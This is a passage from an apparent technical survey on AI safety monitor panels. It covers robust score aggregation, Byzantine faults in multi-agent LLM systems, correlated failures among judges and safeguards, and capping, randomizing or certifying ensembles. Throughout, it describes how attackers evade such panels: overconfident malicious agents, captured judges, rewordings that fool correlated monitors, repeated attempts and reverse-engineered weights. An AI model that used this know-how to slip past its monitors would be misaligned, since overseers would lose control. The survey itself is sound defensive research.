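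In a more realistic test, each corrupted score was set at random to the lowest or highest value on the scale. With the new rule, a committee of three judges with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 at 30% corruption. Averaging the same judges' scores gave an error of about 1.45, so the new rule reduced the error by about 19% without requiring more computation from the judges. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55, but it was also corrupted in 30% of cases and had no other judge to correct it.

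The geometric median's advantage over averaging was small or absent in other tests. When corrupted scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true ratings, the errors of the two rules stayed within about 0.3 of each other. Averaging did slightly better when the researchers added random noise that left the scores right on average. Without any added corruption, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher, with a typical difference of 0.9%, which is a small loss of accuracy in return for protection against one badly wrong judge.

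The protection ends when two of three judges are corrupted on the same reply. If corruption is independent, this happens on 21.6% of replies when each judge is corrupted 30% of the time, and on half of replies at 50%. Two corrupted judges that give random extreme scores may still disagree, which leaves the honest judge some influence. An attacker who controlled both would make them agree, and the geometric median would then equal their shared score exactly. An average would still give the honest judge a third of the weight.

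Acharya and colleagues found little benefit from a fourth judge because their judges' errors were correlated, and they conclude that panels like theirs need about three. That advice concerns accuracy; a developer who wants to withstand two captured judges needs at least five, even if the extra two hardly improve the ratings. The experiments also measured the quality of replies, not the detection of dangerous ones. When each monitor returns a single score and the only decision is whether to block, the geometric median is again a majority vote.

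### Success with six faulty agents out of seven

Some systems in which language-model agents answer a question, exchange their answers and revise them appear to tolerate a share of faulty agents far above the limit of one half. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that a method called CP-WBFT reached the right answer even when six of seven agents, or 85.7%, were faulty.

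CP-WBFT gives each agent a confidence between 0 and 1, which either the agent states or a probe estimates from the agent's activations. An agent adopts another agent's answer if the other agent is more confident. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break a tie. The table shows the results when every agent could communicate with every other.

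| Task and source of confidence | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end | Rounds decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Safety, stated | 25.7% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Mathematics, probe | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety, probe | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

The faulty agents were weaker language models trying to answer correctly, not attackers. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task on which weak models tended to do worse than strong ones. In the first row, 70% of the answers were right before the agents communicated. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six faulty ones would still have been right about 65% of the time.

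The results with the probe are more impressive, because on average only one agent in seven was right at first. The probe gave the system information that a vote doesn't use. In a separate test, the best probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 84–95% accuracy, so a confident minority could outweigh an unsure majority. But ten correct decisions out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74%, and the questions were hand-picked.

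These results don't contradict the limit of one half. The limit means that for any rule that relies only on the members' reports, some behavior by half of them will defeat it, not that every kind of failure will. For example, a weak model that reports low confidence in a wrong answer helps the system ignore that answer, whereas an attacker would claim complete confidence.

Under CP-WBFT's formula, one attacker that can set its own confidence could beat six honest agents. If the six are right and each reports a confidence of 0.95, while the attacker reports 1.0, the attacker's answer has the highest average confidence. The honest agents would adopt that answer before the final choice. Against such an attacker, the method withstands fewer faulty members than a majority vote.

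### Let the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, made this objection and tested it. In their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, no agent's claim about its own reliability counts. In each round, every agent does the following:

1. It scores its own answer and every answer it receives.
2. It discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, and only those that score below its own.
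3. It revises its answer using the rest.

The table shows how often a majority vote after six rounds was right, with every agent connected to every other. Most tests had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one attacker, which sent answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The last row comes from a harder test with four strong agents and three attackers.

| Task | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
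|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from the MATH collection | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, three attackers | 10.0% | 93.3% |

One dishonest agent ruined CP-WBFT on most of these tasks. Scoring on the receiving side prevented most of the damage, but in the last row it did worse than a simple vote would have. The four honest agents, all running GPT-5.6-sol, solved every problem before the discussion began, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time. Discussion gave the attackers a chance to change the honest agents' answers. A panel of monitors that report independently to a trusted aggregator doesn't give attackers this chance.

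The method also relies on the agents recognizing a right answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of attacker, on questions with definite answers. Checking a solution to a mathematics problem can be easier than finding one, and an agent that can check answers reliably doesn't need an honest majority. But checking a verdict on whether a prompt is dangerous may be no easier than reaching one.

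*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested the classical limit more directly. Fifteen honest agents, each running a small Llama model, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Under the one-third limit, a suitable method can guarantee agreement with up to seven Byzantine agents, but the language models often failed with far fewer. With two Byzantine agents, between 0% and 80% of runs ended in agreement, depending on the settings, and some runs failed even with none. The theorem guarantees only that a working method exists, and agents instructed to cooperate may not follow one.

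Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removed the lowest and highest numbers before each agent saw them. When it removed six from each end, all runs succeeded with zero, two or four Byzantine agents, so the developer didn't need to know the exact number of attackers. There were only ten runs for each number of attackers, however. In another experiment, the filter kept working beyond the one-third limit. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the Byzantine agents' behavior, since they didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removed their numbers. Attackers who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it, as the researchers point out.

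Attackers can also learn to be more persuasive. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a single malicious agent that remained effective even when the other agents used existing defenses against Byzantine members.

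## When monitors fail together

Robust combining rules protect a panel only while fewer than half of its monitors are wrong at the same time. If the monitors tend to miss the same inputs, the panel can fail even when no attacker has compromised any of them.

### How often two monitors miss the same prompt

Suppose two monitors see the same dangerous prompts and miss them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

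joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous prompts and their misses are independent, they both miss the same prompt 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the definition of correlation gives a joint miss rate of 6.4%, so the second monitor misses 64% of the dangerous prompts that got past the first.

Two monitors can share weaknesses even when the correlation between their misses is low. If one misses 10% of prompts and the other 2%, that correlation can't exceed 0.43. At 0.43, the weaker monitor misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it to the stronger one catches nothing new.

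Correlated errors also make majority voting less reliable. If three monitors each have a 10% miss rate and their errors are independent, the majority vote has a miss rate of 2.8%. That rises to between 6.4% and 13.6% if the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.6, depending on how often all three monitors fail at once. At the upper end of that range, majority voting is worse than using a single monitor.

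### Independently written programs

Software engineers relied on programs failing independently long before anyone built panels of language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions decides each output. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

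Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the 127 or so that their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Copying is unlikely, since the students were told not to discuss the project and the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

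The experiment covered only one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that voting is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

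### When attackers choose the inputs

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same reasoning to systems that detect intruders on a network. They give each detector a probability θ(x) of missing a particular attack x. For a random attack,

joint miss rate = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + cov(θ(A), θ(B))

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Two detectors can therefore fail together more often than expected by chance, even if they run on separate machines and their errors on any given attack are independent.

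The table gives an example with two kinds of dangerous prompt, plain and disguised. If the two kinds are equally common, each monitor misses 10% of dangerous prompts on average. Within each kind, the monitors' errors are independent.

| | Same weakness | Different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor misses | 19% of disguised, 1% of plain | 19% of disguised, 1% of plain |
| Second monitor misses | 19% of disguised, 1% of plain | 1% of disguised, 19% of plain |
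| Both miss, equal mix | 1.8% | 0.19% |
| Both miss, disguised prompts only | 3.6% | 0.19% |

Two monitors with different weaknesses have a joint miss rate below the 1% expected if their errors were independent. They also still perform well when the attacker sends only disguised prompts, which doubles the other pair's joint miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini stress that attackers control the mix of attack types, and recommend measuring detectors separately on each type instead of reporting one average. A developer who doubts that errors are independent within a type can still use the better monitor's miss rate for that type as an upper limit on the joint miss rate. For the pair with different weaknesses, that limit is 1% for any mix of attacks.

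The paper is theoretical and has no measurements of real detectors. It also assumes that the developer knows the types of attack, but an attacker may invent a new one that both monitors miss.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Researchers have measured correlated errors most thoroughly in panels of language-model judges. If N judges have an average correlation of γ, the error of their average score varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

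effective panel size = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

Three judges with γ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges never raises the effective size above 1/γ, which is 2 here.

Acharya and colleagues, who proposed the geometric median for panels of judges, recorded whether each of 13 judges came close to the reference rating of a reply. The average correlation between judges on this measure was 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the benchmark and on what counted as close. The judges' raw scores had correlations of 0.49 to 0.71, but these partly reflect judges being right about the same replies.

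In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. A third study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), measured ten judges whose weights are public.

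| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective size | Upper limit, 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | 3 | 0.45–0.53 | about 1.5 | about 2 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

In Kohli's main test, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best judge alone was right 71.8% of the time. A simulated panel of independent judges with the same accuracy was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

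Learned weights hardly helped when Kohli tested them on four datasets. The methods included weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others. Even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. Weighting can reduce a bad judge's influence, but it can't add information that none of the judges has.

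The labels in these datasets are partly a matter of interpretation, so some of the shared errors may come from a shared reading of the task that differs from most people's. The same pattern appears on questions with definite answers, where that explanation is less plausible. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

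### Better models make more similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

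Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The figures also measure only how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Two monitors that answer only "dangerous" or "harmless" always give the same answer when both are wrong, so the number that matters for them is how often that happens.

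Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For yes-or-no answers, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of cases. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 92.8% instead, their similarity is 0.6. This similarity equals ρ when the models have equal error rates. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

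The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. They warn that panels of judges could lose their independence as models improve. The models tested are now old, but the trend suggests that newer ones may be more alike.

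Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Feedback from such a judge would probably favor monitors that share its weaknesses.

### Measuring safeguards under attack

None of these studies of language models included an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed, however, attacked their stack of seven safeguards to find out whether any two share a weakness. They used 100 harmful requests and two target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and repeated the attacks three times.

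They point out that researchers often confuse three quantities:

- Co-vulnerability is whether the same harmful requests can get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each.
- Co-failure is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The formula for the joint miss rate applies to this quantity.
- The assembled failure rate is how often an attacker gets past the complete system.

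The same request can get past each of two safeguards with a different prompt, even if each safeguard would have stopped the prompt written for the other. In that case, co-vulnerability is high and co-failure is low.

To interpret co-vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked Vicuna repeatedly with no safeguard in place. The results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. A pair of safeguards shows a shared weakness of its own only if its correlation exceeds this baseline. Five of the 21 pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the baseline differed by 0.094, so no pair was distinguishable from it. Among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

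The experiment can't show that the safeguards' common failures come from the way they work, but it also doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. A study without the baseline could easily have reported correlations of around 0.6 as evidence that safeguards share blind spots.

Co-failure was misleading for a different reason. Monitors that block nothing always fail together. The researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, and some pairs had correlations of up to 1.0. But four of the seven blocked almost none of the prompts, and their results correlated about as strongly with those of the unprotected model.

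The third comparison has the clearest practical consequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the six safeguards other than the guard classifier and counted the requests that got past all of them in separate tests. From this count, they estimated that 47.3% of attacks on the six together would succeed, but 57.3% did. For Llama-2, the estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%. All four pairs they attacked as combined systems also failed more often than predicted.

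They attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. An attack that succeeds in one run sometimes fails in the next, and a composed estimate counts only requests that succeeded in every run, so it would be too low even if the safeguards had no effect. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on about 67% of requests. The composed estimate for the stack's two probes was also 67%, while attacks on the assembled pair succeeded 75% of the time.

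Interactions between safeguards are easier to see on harmless prompts, where no attack is involved. The complete stack refused more of these prompts than separate tests had predicted. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so the others receive different inputs than they did in separate tests. A panel whose monitors only read and score would avoid this problem, but its developer should still test attacks against the whole panel instead of combining results from separate tests.

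The study used small target models from 2023, one set of requests, and only single-message attacks. The estimates for individual pairs are also imprecise, with a typical 95% interval 0.34 wide. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline varied between 0.17 and 0.50, which made comparing pairs uninformative. The method works worst for strong safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks nearly everything leaves too few failures to correlate.

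### Shared evidence

Monitors built on different models may still depend on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied panels that check payments proposed by an AI agent. Twelve small language models from four families each compared the payment with one of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier.

Which monitors failed together depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks that reliably made monitors approve a fraudulent payment always worked through one of the sources, and misled only the monitors that read that source. Attacks that made monitors block a correct payment used misleading notes, and affected monitors that follow planted instructions, whichever source they read. Three of the strongest commercial models ignored such notes in all but one case, so they mostly avoided this second kind of joint failure,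 but a falsified source still misled the models that read it.

Zanolini then compared counting votes with counting sources. A rule that approved a payment only if the approving monitors had read at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments in a test that included attacks. The best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% and was equally safe against fraud. Counting sources didn't fully solve the problem, because one attack left all the approving monitors relying on a single source. Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's details with the records solved this for the attacks in the study.

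Most panels that guard a chatbot can't divide the evidence this way, since the only evidence is the prompt and the reply. The approach suits agents better, because monitors can often check an agent's actions against outside records.

### Counting one weakness twice

A learned aggregator can correct for correlated errors if they appear in its training data. For example, it can learn to treat two monitors as one if they always make the same mistakes. But the training data contains mainly ordinary inputs, and the monitors' errors can be correlated differently under attack.

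Suppose monitor A is right 95% of the time and monitors B and C are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors on ordinary inputs. The best possible weights for such inputs are the monitors' log-odds, 2.94, 2.20 and 2.20, and the weighted vote is right 98.1% of the time. An attacker then finds a way to reword prompts that misleads both B and C, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar examples. A still flags 95% of the reworded prompts, but the aggregator adds B's and C's weights as if their errors were still independent. Together they outweigh A by 4.39 to 2.94, so every reworded prompt gets through.

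The developer could not have seen this problem in the ordinary data. Capping each monitor's weight wouldn't help, because neither B nor C has an especially large weight. Aggregators that learn from agreement between monitors instead of correct answers are more vulnerable to this problem, because monitors with the same weakness agree even when they are wrong.

Training an aggregator on attacks helps only if future attacks resemble them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the guard classifier reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but reduced the rate for another kind only from 22% to 19%. Adding an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse had no effect on the first kind and reduced the success rate of the second to 7%. An aggregator trained on the first kind would have learned to rely almost entirely on the guard classifier.

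### What a second monitor still adds

A second monitor helps less when its failures are correlated with the first's, but it is rarely useless. In the example with ρ = 0.6, a panel that blocks a prompt if either monitor raises an alarm misses 6.4% of dangerous prompts, compared with 10% for one monitor alone. The second monitor removes more than a third of the misses, while an independent one would remove 90%. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar result for software, where experiments found strongly correlated failures but systems with several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

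Correlated false alarms even help such a panel. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the pair flags 2.0% when their errors are independent but only 1.4% when the correlation is 0.6. The developer therefore has to compare the pair with the better monitor alone at a lower threshold, which would also catch more dangerous prompts but raise more false alarms.

Adding a second monitor sometimes improves detection too little to justify it. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked had a lower failure rate than its stronger member alone, while the six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that average correlation barely predicts the gain from combining monitors, so it isn't a dependable guide to which monitor to add. A developer can instead collect the attacks that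 get past the existing panel and count how many the new monitor catches. This count will probably overstate the benefit because the attacker hasn't yet adapted to the new monitor, so the developer then has to repeat the attacks against the enlarged panel.

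## Capping, randomizing and certifying the combination

A developer can also keep the same monitors and change how the aggregator uses them. The developer can limit each monitor's weight, choose monitors at random, hide the weights, or try to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the panel's decision.

### Spreading the weight

A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, so a spammer who guesses which words have the largest weights can get past it by changing only those. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weight more evenly across words, which forces the spammer to change more of them. One of their methods trains many filters on random subsets of the words and averages the resulting weights. Weaker words gain weight in the filters that leave out the strongest ones.

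Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, describe a measure called weight evenness. If F(k) is the share of the total weight that the k heaviest of d features hold, then

E = 2 / (d − 1) × (d − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(d))

E is 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight. The earlier five-monitor panel has an evenness of 0.67 when the formula is applied to monitors instead of words. Weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 lead to the same decisions but have an evenness of 0.71, so a panel can become more even without being harder to attack. The paper also uses a more direct measure, the hardness of evasion, which is the average number of changes an attacker needs to get a malicious sample past the detector.

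Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, put a hard limit on each weight in Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin checks whether an app contains certain items, such as a permission or a web address, and adds up the weights of those it finds. Adding or removing one item moves the score by that item's weight, so for K changes

change in score ≤ sum of the K largest weights ≤ K × largest weight

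If a malicious app scores 4 above the threshold and the largest weight is 2.5, two changes may be enough to hide it. If the weights are capped at 0.5, the attacker needs at least eight. The cap helps because it makes the detector base its score on more items. Rescaling the weights and the threshold together wouldn't help, and the same is true for a stacker.

In the tests, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the capped one. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who knew everything about the ordinary detector cut its detection rate to 60% with two changes per app. The capped detector's rate fell to 60% only after 15 changes. Without an attack, the capped detector caught slightly less malware than the ordinary one. A third detector, which averaged 50 models much as Kolcz and Teo had suggested, caught the most, over 96%, and its largest weight was about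 1.

The capped detector must use many more items, some of them redundant. The cap also stops helping once an attacker has changed the app so much that it contains nearly the same items as a harmless one, because no set of weights can then separate the two. Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already objected that spreading the weight is a very generic remedy. They instead trained classifiers to perform as well as possible after an attacker deletes the features whose loss does the most damage.

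### Capping a monitor's weight

These experiments limited the weights of features inside one detector, but the same arithmetic should apply to a panel of monitors. If monitors report scores between 0 and 1, K captured monitors can change the weighted sum of scores by at most the sum of the K largest weights. Logits are unbounded, so if the panel adds logits, the developer has to cap the scores as well.

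The table shows how a cap would affect the five-monitor panel, in which A is 95% accurate and B is 80% accurate. A captured monitor always gives the wrong answer.

| Highest weight allowed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy if A is captured | Accuracy if B is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (A has 2.94) | 96.0% | 29.4% | 92.9% |
| 2.00 | 95.3% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| 1.39 | 93.2% | 71.8% | 78.3% |

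A cap of 2.00 lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point and nearly doubles accuracy when an attacker captures A. But it gives B more influence, so capturing B does more damage than before. At a cap of 1.39 the panel decides by simple majority, and lowering the cap further changes nothing.

A cap can't lower the largest weight as far in a small panel of monitors as it can in Drebin. If the weights add up to 1, the largest can be as low as 0.0001 when there are 10,000 of them, but no lower than 0.2 when there are five. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a detector using fewer features can be easier to evade. A cap also doesn't protect against one rewording that misleads several monitors.

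A stacker may have no explicit weights to cap. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Melis, Scalas and colleagues measured how evenly the features contributed to individual decisions in such models. Detectors with more even contributions were more robust when contributions were calculated from the features' values as well as the gradient, but the gradient alone was an unreliable guide. A developer could compute the same measure for the monitors' scores in a stacker, although nobody in these studies tried it.

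### Choosing a monitor at random

An aggregator can draw one monitor at random for each prompt, as the multiplicative-weights rule in AEGIS does, instead of combining them all. The attacker then doesn't know which monitor to fool.

Perdomo and Singer model this as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender chooses a probability for each classifier, p. The attacker chooses a perturbation v within a set limit, or a random mixture of several, q. The payoff M is the chance that the selected classifier is wrong. At the equilibrium, with best strategies p\* and q\*,

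min over classifiers c of M(c, q\*) = max over perturbations v of M(p\*, v) = λ

The attacker's best mixture of perturbations makes every classifier wrong at least a fraction λ of the time, and the defender's best mixture of classifiers limits every perturbation to a success rate of at most λ.

Suppose one rewording of a prompt fools only monitor A and another fools only monitor B. If the defender picks a monitor by coin toss, either rewording succeeds half the time, so λ is 1/2. If a third rewording fools both monitors, λ is 1 and the coin toss doesn't help. Randomizing can therefore help only on inputs where no single change fools every monitor.

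Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the attacker's best perturbation is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, even if every classifier is linear and gives yes-or-no answers. The problem is easy for a small, fixed number of linear classifiers, because the attacker can check every combination of answers (five classifiers have only 32). It is also easy for many linear classifiers if one perturbation fools them all, because a standard gradient method finds that perturbation. Randomizing fails completely in this last case, and the hardness result gives no protection there.

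They also attacked five image networks on 100 photos. When the attack targeted a single network, at least one of the five was still right on 99% of the photos, which is the accuracy a defender would get by knowing which network to trust on each photo. An attack on the networks' average output cut this figure to 55%, and their own mixture of perturbations cut it to 24%.

Weak attacks have also made randomized ensembles look much more robust than they are. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) retested a defense that randomly picks one of two networks, choosing the more robust one about 90% of the time. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 photos with perturbations limited to 8/255.

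| System | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | Standard | 45.7% |
| Random choice of two networks | Earlier | 61.1% |
| Random choice of two networks | New | 40.7% |

The earlier attack followed the gradient of the networks' average error, which can miss both networks' weaknesses if they lie in different directions. The new attack considers the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. Giving the earlier attack ten random restarts didn't help. Measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63%, because the attack was maximizing the average error instead of the number of wrong answers. The random pair was less robust than the single network for all five network designs tested.

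Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same perturbation. Randomizing beats the better classifier if and only if

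P > |η₁ − η₂|

The best strategy is then to choose between the two classifiers with a fair coin toss, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P) / 2. If the classifiers fail on 30% and 40% of inputs and P is 20%, this strategy fails on 25%. If the second classifier instead fails on 55%, the defender should always use the first. So with two classifiers, a developer gains nothing by learning uneven probabilities such as 90% and 10%.

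With more classifiers, the randomized system is never worse than its worst member, a guarantee that adding logits doesn't give. At best, randomizing among n equally robust classifiers divides the error rate by n. The paper's own training method fell far short of this limit. A random choice among five small networks had 47.4% robust accuracy, compared with 42.0% for one network. If all five had been as robust as that one, the theoretical maximum would have been 88%. The more practical benefit was a reduction in computation. A random choice among four larger networks needed a quarter of the computation of an ensemble that ran all four every time, and was almost exactly as robust (52.13% versus 52.15%).

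A panel of safety monitors can block whenever any monitor raises an alarm, an option that image classifiers with many classes lack. In the example with error rates of 30% and 40% on dangerous prompts, at most 10% of prompts have a version that gets past both monitors, so this rule would miss at most 10%, compared with 25% for the coin toss. However, it would cost more to run and cause more false alarms. Randomizing also gives an attacker a reason to try again. A prompt that passes half the time has an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three independent attempts, unless the developer reacts to the first alarm.

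### Keeping the weights secret

Another reason to randomize is to keep an attacker from learning how a system decides. Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied random decision functions for this purpose in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. A developer can also keep the weights unpublished.

This gives little protection if the system reveals its exact score. A score sum of three monitors has the form

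z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + b

Someone who knows the three monitors' scores for an input and sees z has one equation with four unknowns. In principle, four sufficiently different inputs are enough to solve for all of them. Panels built from public models are the most exposed, because anyone can run those models to get their scores.

An answer of "blocked" or "allowed" reveals much less, only which side of the threshold z is on. But an attacker may not need the exact weights, because very different weights can produce the same decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly and studied how an attacker could reverse engineer it, using spam filters as their test case.

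Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers who didn't know Drebin's trained weights but knew the learning method and trained a copy on other apps. They call even the capped detector's performance unsatisfying against both these attackers and those with full knowledge. Attackers with less information, who only imitated harmless apps, were less effective. Withholding the scores is therefore a sensible precaution, but a developer should still test the panel against someone who knows the weights.

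### What a certificate proves

Testing can show only that the attacks someone tried have failed. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) makes this criticism of earlier ensembles that relied on diversity. A certificate, like those for cascades of image classifiers, proves that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a particular input.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, distinguish stability from robustness. A classifier is stable on an input if it gives the same answer for every altered version the attacker is allowed to create. It is robust if that answer is also correct. A monitor that flags everything is stable on every input, so a certificate of stability means little without a measure of accuracy.

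Certifying an ensemble requires checking its members together. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three decision trees, each of which compares the same number with a threshold. The number is 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. The first tree errs if the number falls to 10 or below, and the second errs if it rises above 12. The third is always right because its threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so the majority vote is always right. In large ensembles, checking which attacks are compatible is NP-complete.

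Their solution is to train ensembles that are easy to check. If the attacker can change each number by at most k, thresholds for the same number in different trees must be more than 2k apart. Changing one number can then affect at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. The checker finds the smallest change that makes each tree wrong, adds up the smallest of these until they cover a majority of trees, and tests whether the sum is within the attacker's total limit. This is the easy version of the earlier bribery problem, in which every voter has the same weight.

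The developer first trains an ordinary ensemble and then prunes it until it meets the condition. On four public datasets, Calzavara and colleagues could check the pruned ensembles within seconds. These ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones but somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. The method makes a proof possible but loses the kind of protection in the three-tree example, where one attack ruled out the other. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method from majority votes to ensembles that add up the trees' scores.

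### Margins and gradients

For neural networks, a certificate for a score sum depends on the members' margins and gradients. A member's margin m is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival, and its gradient g shows how quickly that lead changes as the input changes. If the members are linear and the attacker can move the input by a distance of up to ε,

smallest possible margin = (w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ) − ε × ‖w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ‖

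The answer is safe if the margin minus ε times the length of the gradient is above zero. Suppose two members each have a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, and ε is 1.2. An attacker could lower either member's margin to −0.2 and fool it. If their gradients are at right angles, the average gradient has a length of only 0.71, and the average of the two members keeps a margin of at least 0.15. If the gradients point the same way, averaging doesn't help. Large margins and differing gradients therefore make an ensemble easier to certify.

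Neural networks aren't linear, so a certificate also needs a limit on how much the gradient can change within the allowed distance. Without that limit, the formula describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. This is why gradients that differed at the original image were not enough to protect the ensembles that later attacks broke.

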